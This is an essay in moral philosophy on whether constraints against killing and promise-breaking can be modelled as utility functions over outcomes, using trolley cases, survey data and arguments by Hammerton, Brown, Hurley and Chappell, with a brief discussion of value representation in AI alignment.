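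Counting a person's own acts among the outcomes she values gives up the proxy view, though it may look like a defence of it. The proxy view predicts that she will stop minding an act once she knows it will do no harm, whereas the rewritten account lets her go on minding. In the notation of the sealed-envelope experiment, the rewritten account moves d inside x in her preferences u(x, d) without changing what she wants. We still have to decide whether a list of outcomes that includes her own acts is a good description of what she wants. One way to find out is to write such a list and work out what she would do if she followed it.

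### A utility function that counts killings

Suppose that the woman on the footbridge chooses whatever gives the highest value of

U = −(deaths) − 10 × (killings by me)

If she kills someone, she loses 1 for the death and 10 for having caused it.

| Her choice | Score if she kills | Score if she doesn't | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one man to save five | −11 | −5 | Refuses |
| Push one man to save twelve | −11 | −12 | Pushes |
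| Kill one person to stop a stranger from killing five | −11 | −5 | Refuses |
| Kill one person now to stop herself from killing five later | −11 | −55 | Kills |

Leaving aside her own later killings for now, she behaves like a real person. She won't push a man to save five people, but she will to save twelve. She would also rather let a stranger commit five murders than commit one herself.

The weight of 10 is arbitrary, and people presumably differ in how much they mind killing. Call the weight w, so that each killing costs 1 + w. The same formula can then describe what people said about Harry, who could foil a terrorist attack by killing bystanders. They should approve of his plan if

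number saved > number killed × (1 + w)

| Harry's plan | Approve if w is below | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 people to save 100 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 1 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 99 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 99 | 81% |

On this reading, about a quarter of people gave almost no extra weight to the killing, about a fifth minded it at least 99 times as much as a death, and everyone else was somewhere in between. The formula also correctly predicts that people would be as willing to let Harry kill one person to save a hundred as to let him take a 2% chance of killing one to save two. It fits well for such a simple formula, but doubts about whether the plan would work could explain the answers instead.

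### Killing now to kill less later

The function gives the wrong answer when the woman's own future killings are at stake. For example, suppose a man programs a drone to kill five people next week, releases it and then regrets it. He can stop it only by killing an innocent bystander today. The function favors killing the bystander, because −11 is better than −55. A strict constraint against killing rules this out before any totals are compared. The bystander could fairly object that he shouldn't have to die to reduce the number of people someone else kills.

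*Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (Hammerton, 2020) shows that a constraint can take several forms that are easy to confuse. For example, Sylvia has promised to be at a friend's party at two o'clock and hails the last taxi, but two strangers need it to keep their own promises. Under any reasonable rule about keeping one's promises, she should take the taxi, even though this means two broken promises instead of one.

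The rules give different results when Sylvia can't keep all her own promises. Suppose she owes César something today and owes Asha and Beth something next week. She can keep either her promise to César or her promises to Asha and Beth.

| Rule | What it tells Sylvia |
|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Whatever she does is wrong |
| Never break a promise when you are able to keep it | Nothing, because she can't keep all three |
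| Break as few promises as possible overall | Let César down |
| Break as few promises as possible at each moment | Keep her word to César and let the others down next week |

Hammerton rejects a flat ban on breaking promises because it gives Sylvia no help. It doesn't even rank breaking one promise as better than breaking all three. He concludes that constraints must require people to minimize their own violations, and that this makes constraints easy to state in terms of outcomes.

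Hammerton intends this argument to cover every constraint, but it is much less persuasive about killing than about promises. It is quite persuasive about promises because most people would probably break a promise to one friend today to avoid breaking promises to two next week. A function that counts a person's own violations over a lifetime may therefore describe how people treat their promises but badly misdescribe how they treat killing.

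One repair is to count only the killings that the man commits now:

U today = −(deaths) − 10 × (killings I commit today)

He then leaves the bystander alone. But next week, when the drone reaches its targets, he will apply the same formula to the same events and get a different answer.

| What happens | Score today | Score next week |
|---|---|---|
| He kills the bystander today | −11 | −1 |
| His drone kills five people next week | −5 | −55 |

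Today he prefers to spare the bystander. Next week he will wish he hadn't, and he can already see this coming. (If we say that he killed the five when he released the drone, next week's scores are −1 and −5, and he still changes his mind.)

The repaired function also gives odd results in an ordinary footbridge case. Suppose someone with this function learns on Monday that he will be standing on the bridge on Tuesday, with the trolley on its way. A killing on Tuesday isn't one of Monday's killings, so on Monday he scores pushing the man at −1 and refusing at −5, and he would pay someone to make sure that he pushes. On Tuesday the scores are −11 and −5, and he would pay to get out of the arrangement. This change is odd because people who can't bear the thought of killing a man don't usually find it easier to bear when the killing is a day away.

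Hammerton points out that a rule about the present moment also gives a person no reason to take steps today, such as setting an alarm, to avoid breaking a promise tomorrow. Anyone who adopts the rule has to add another about planning ahead.

How ordinary people treat these cases is partly an empirical question. *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (2009), by Lopez, Zamzow, Gill and Nichols, examines the role of constraints in everyday moral thinking. May describes Nichols's later work as suggesting that people usually understand "don't break promises" as a rule about their own promises rather than as an instruction to reduce the total number of broken promises.

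The answers about Harry are harder to reconcile with a strict constraint, since about half of participants would have him kill one person to stop terrorists from killing two. Many people may well think the rule is about their own acts, but they don't all treat it as absolute.

None of this shows whether people would kill someone to reduce the number of killings they commit themselves. Ordinary moral education wouldn't settle it, because breaking a promise you could easily have kept violates all of Hammerton's rules at once. An experiment could ask people whether they would kill one person to prevent five killings, and vary whether they or a stranger would commit the five. If people were much more willing to kill when the five killings would be their own, they would be trying to keep their own total down. If it made no difference, they would be objecting to the killing they were asked to commit.

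### What else the function has to fit

The formula treats every killing alike, so the woman who won't push the man also won't throw the switch. In both cases, acting scores −11 and not acting scores −5. Yet 81% of people in the large international survey endorsed throwing the switch. To agree with them, she needs a smaller weight for deaths that are side effects. With a weight of 2, throwing the switch scores −3, so she does it. She also needs an extra penalty for personal force, which made actions look worse only when the harm was a means to an end. Whether a death is a means or a side effect depends on her plan, so the "outcome" now has to include what she was trying to do.

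The function also needs a definition of killing. A doctor who turns off a patient's ventilator could be described as killing the patient or as ceasing to keep him alive. *Non-Consequentialism Demystified* (Nye, Plunkett and Ku, 2015) mentions the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that it is particularly hard to give a plausible account of people who interrupt help they are already giving. With a weight of 10, the doctor's act is eleven times as bad under the first description as under the second. People who find the case unclear don't seem to alternate between judgments that far apart.

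Berman and Kupor found that people were more than twice as willing to push a man to save three others if they had to push another man anyway. The function assigns the same penalty to each man's death, so it predicts the same answer in both cases. We could make the penalty larger for the first killing than for the second. But if the function counts killings over a lifetime, someone who once killed a pedestrian in a car accident has already incurred the larger penalty and should find it easier to push the man. The larger penalty therefore has to apply to the first killing in each decision.

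The weight people give to their own wrongdoing can't be infinite, because they accept small risks of killing someone. S. A. Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute ban on lying can be rewritten as each person giving infinite negative value to their own lies. If the same were true of killing, nobody could justify driving to the shops, because any chance of killing a pedestrian, however small, multiplied by infinity is still infinite. If killing someone instead counts as 10 lives lost, a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so is as bad as losing a millionth of a life, which most drivers would accept to buy a pint of milk.

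A finite weight can't explain every judgment, though. Nelkin and colleagues' participants were willing to raise the risk of death for each of four bystanders from 0% to 25% to save two people, but not from 75% to 100%, although either change adds one expected death. Accepting the first change requires a w below 1 and rejecting the second requires a w above 1, so the function would have to treat the last 25 percentage points of risk differently from the first 25.

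Guilt may be the hardest thing for such an account to explain. If the woman pushes the man to save twelve people, she has chosen an outcome worth −11 over one worth −12 and done the best she could, but many people in her position would still feel guilty. Hammerton thinks that guilt belongs to whatever earlier mistake made the violation unavoidable. In his example, a man admits in advance that he will have to break a promise because he failed to prepare, makes amends, and receives forgiveness. When he later breaks the promise, he has nothing further to feel guilty about. This seems right about him, but the woman on the bridge made no earlier mistake.

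A defender of the function could say that the −10 stands for her guilt. But Nye and colleagues argue that guilt essentially includes a motive to make amends, which the function leaves out. The man is dead and she has killed him, so nothing she does now will change either number. To represent her wanting to visit his family and apologise, the function needs another term specifically about that family. Adding everything into one total also hides the distinction Nichols and Mallon found that people draw between breaking a moral rule and doing wrong all things considered. Someone who feels guilty about a killing she would commit again seems to be making that distinction.

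### Whether the rewriting explains anything

With enough terms, the function could probably match most of what people do. But each new term comes from observing what people do and writing it into the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general procedure like this for moral theories, which is to find out which acts a theory permits and then rank their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. For example, a believer who thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it can become a consequentialist who thinks the best outcomes are those in which he keeps the Ten Commandments. He will behave as he did before, but his new theory leaves out God's will, which was his reason for not lying.

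A utilitarian can also restate their theory in Kantian terms, by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. Dreier and others conclude that the two ways of writing a theory differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. If they are right, we learn nothing about people from the fact that all their preferences can be written as preferences about outcomes. We could write them that way whether people treated killing as a proxy for harm or hated it for its own sake.

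Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the procedure has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, which is complete and consistent, and that an act is right if and only if it brings about a world that ranks at least as high as any other available. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it gives everyone the same aim, never makes all of a person's options wrong, and never changes how it ranks two options because a third becomes available.

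A constraint against killing gives people different aims, because it requires Abe to avoid killings by Abe and Bert to avoid killings by Bert. Brown considers whether they might share the aim of "not killing", as two runners share the aim of winning the race. But nobody ever chooses between a world seen from Abe's position and a world seen from Bert's, so a shared ranking could compare the two in any way without affecting what anyone does. Many rankings would therefore fit equally well, while Brown's definition requires exactly one. He concludes that constraints give each person a different thing to maximise.

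In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, N. R. Howard disagrees with Brown and argues that a theory that assesses outcomes in the first person can give everyone the same aim and still include constraints. People must think in something like this way. A man who reads about a fatal accident and then realises that he was the driver learns something that matters enormously to him, although he already knew how many people had died. It doesn't much matter whether Brown or Howard is right when describing people one at a time, since nobody expects Abe and Bert to have the same preferences.

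Brown's other conditions do exclude some people, such as those who believe that they will do wrong whatever they choose. Hammerton's example is the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a concentration camp guard forces to pick which of her children will die. A ranking can represent her choice, or a tie between the options, but not her belief that neither choice was permissible.

A numerical example illustrates the condition about extra options. Suppose someone thinks it is fine to do anything that produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as the best thing she could do. If her options produce 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so she accepts 100 and rejects 80. If a 60 replaces the 120, the cut-off drops to 80 and she accepts both 80 and 100. Her opinion of 80 compared with 100 has changed because of an option she isn't going to take, and no fixed ranking of the outcomes can reproduce that change.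 Many people who ask only whether they have done enough may think this way.

Order effects cause a similar problem. If a philosopher approves of throwing a switch when she reads that case first, but not when she reads it after the footbridge case, no fixed ranking of the outcomes gives both answers. One could add "I read about the footbridge first" to the outcome, but the order in which she read the cases isn't something she cares about.

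So the claim that people have preferences over outcomes in the broad sense rules out some patterns of choice, and people may show a few of them. But it doesn't rule out refusing to push the man, or telling the truth when a lie would do more good, which are the patterns this dispute is about.

### Wanting to act and wanting an act to happen

Paul Hurley objects to an earlier step in the rewriting. In *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* (2019), he distinguishes two ways in which people "bring about" a state of affairs. In the first, a person who does something makes it true that he did it, whatever his reason for acting. In the second, he acts because he wants the world to be a certain way, as when he donates to famine relief so that fewer people starve. Hurley thinks that defenders of outcome-based theories mistakenly infer the second from the first. Someone who keeps a promise does make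 it true that he kept it, but it doesn't follow that he kept it in order to make that true.

People often act for reasons that don't mention a state of affairs. In one of Hurley's examples, someone breaks eggs because she is making an omelette, so her reason for one action is another action. In another, someone keeps a promise out of respect for the person he made it to. Hurley describes the opposing view as a circle. If only states of affairs have value, all reasons must be reasons to bring them about. If all reasons are like that, every desire must be a desire for some state of affairs, which makes it seem natural that only states of affairs have value. Anyone who starts from the standard theory of rational choice has already accepted these assumptions and will find it difficult to describe a person who doesn't fit them.

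In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley applies this to wanting. The outcome-based account equates wanting to do something with wanting it to be the case that one does it, but the two can differ. A woman who wants to apologise to her brother would hardly be satisfied if a hypnotist made her say the words. Likewise, not wanting to kill is different from wanting the number of killings one commits to be as low as possible. Someone with the second wish would kill the bystander to stop his own drone. The function gives the wrong answer in that case because it represents a reluctance to do something as a wish about how often it happens.

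Nye and colleagues illustrate the distinction with running. Someone who runs because she feels like running has an act-directed motive, which is a motive to run. If somebody paid her for each hour she logged, she might instead have a state-directed motive, which is a motive to bring about a state of the world in which she has run. They think that grief, like guilt, includes an act-directed motive, in this case to honour the person who died, and that admiration includes one to imitate the person admired.

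Their account inclines them to think that, in the footbridge case, a bystander should prefer that the man falls and the five live, and should even prefer that she pushes him, but still shouldn't push him. They say it would be "monstrously narcissistic" for her to want her own conduct to be reasonable more than she wanted four extra people to live. The woman with the utility function looks bad by this standard, because her own part in the one death leads her to rank a world with five deaths above a world with one.

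The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell finds this combination of attitudes hard to accept. He argues that if the bystander believes she ought to refuse, she should also prefer that she refuse, taking everything into account, including the act itself. Otherwise she would have to hope that she fails to do what she ought to do, and could expect to regret doing it. Chappell thinks people should be able to endorse their genuine obligations more wholeheartedly than that. On his view, someone who believes in constraints can prefer an outcome with more deaths, so he isn't assuming that only lives matter.

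He then uses this reply to argue against constraints. Suppose that a person kills one man to prevent five murders, and the plan fails, so all six die. Surely this is vastly worse than if the plan had worked. But someone who thinks the killing is wrong even when it works has to rank the possibilities like this:

five murders, with no killing by her > one killing that prevents the five > six killings, because the plan failed

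The gap between the top and bottom outcomes must be larger than the gap between the middle and the bottom, so if the middle is vastly better than the bottom, the top must be better than the bottom by even more. Yet six killings seem only moderately worse than five. The woman with the utility function avoids this problem by denying that the difference is moderate, because the sixth killing is hers. She scores the outcomes −5 if she doesn't kill, −11 if she kills and the plan works, and −16 if she kills in vain. By her scores, killing in vain is 11 worse than not killing, but only 5 worse than killing when the plan works. Chappell would say that her priorities are wrong, but some real people may have them.

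Nye and colleagues and Chappell are arguing about what people should want, but their arguments also suggest asking a person who refused to push what she was hoping for as she stood there. If she hoped that her resolve would hold, she wanted her refusal to happen, and a preference over outcomes describes her well. If she half hoped that she would find the nerve to push, her refusal came from a motive that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. This second attitude seems quite possible, because some people in the veil-of-ignorance experiments who had wanted someone to push still rejected pushing afterwards.

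### Fitting choices and describing motives

Both of these women refuse to push the man, so the same utility function would fit both their choices. For some purposes that is enough. The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rewrites his theory of duties in terms of outcomes only so that he can use the mathematics of decision theory to handle uncertainty. He doesn't need the rewritten version to explain why anything is wrong. Nye and colleagues think the rewriting may be unnecessary even for handling uncertainty. The mathematics pairs each way the world might be with something the person cares about, which need not be a state of affairs. It can be something she would be doing, such as breaking her promise.

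*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains what can go wrong when engineers write human values as a function for a machine to learn. One common method adds up a reward for each moment, based on the situation and the person's action. It has trouble with promises, because a man posting a letter looks the same whether or not he promised to post it. A utility function over whole histories can include the promise, but it can be too flexible to predict behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may prefer apples, but a function that gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour just as well and is useless for predicting what she will buy next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, so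 predicting their choices in new situations requires modelling those reasons and concepts too.

The captured soldier in Everett and colleagues' experiment was a new situation of this kind. A function fitted to trolley cases might assign −10 to his leader killing him and some positive value to sparing him from torture. Those values are the same whether the soldier begs to die or begs to live, but participants were twice as likely to approve of killing him when he asked to die. Someone who knew that people refuse to push the man on the footbridge partly because he hasn't agreed to it could have predicted this difference, but not from the −10 alone, because it doesn't include information about consent.
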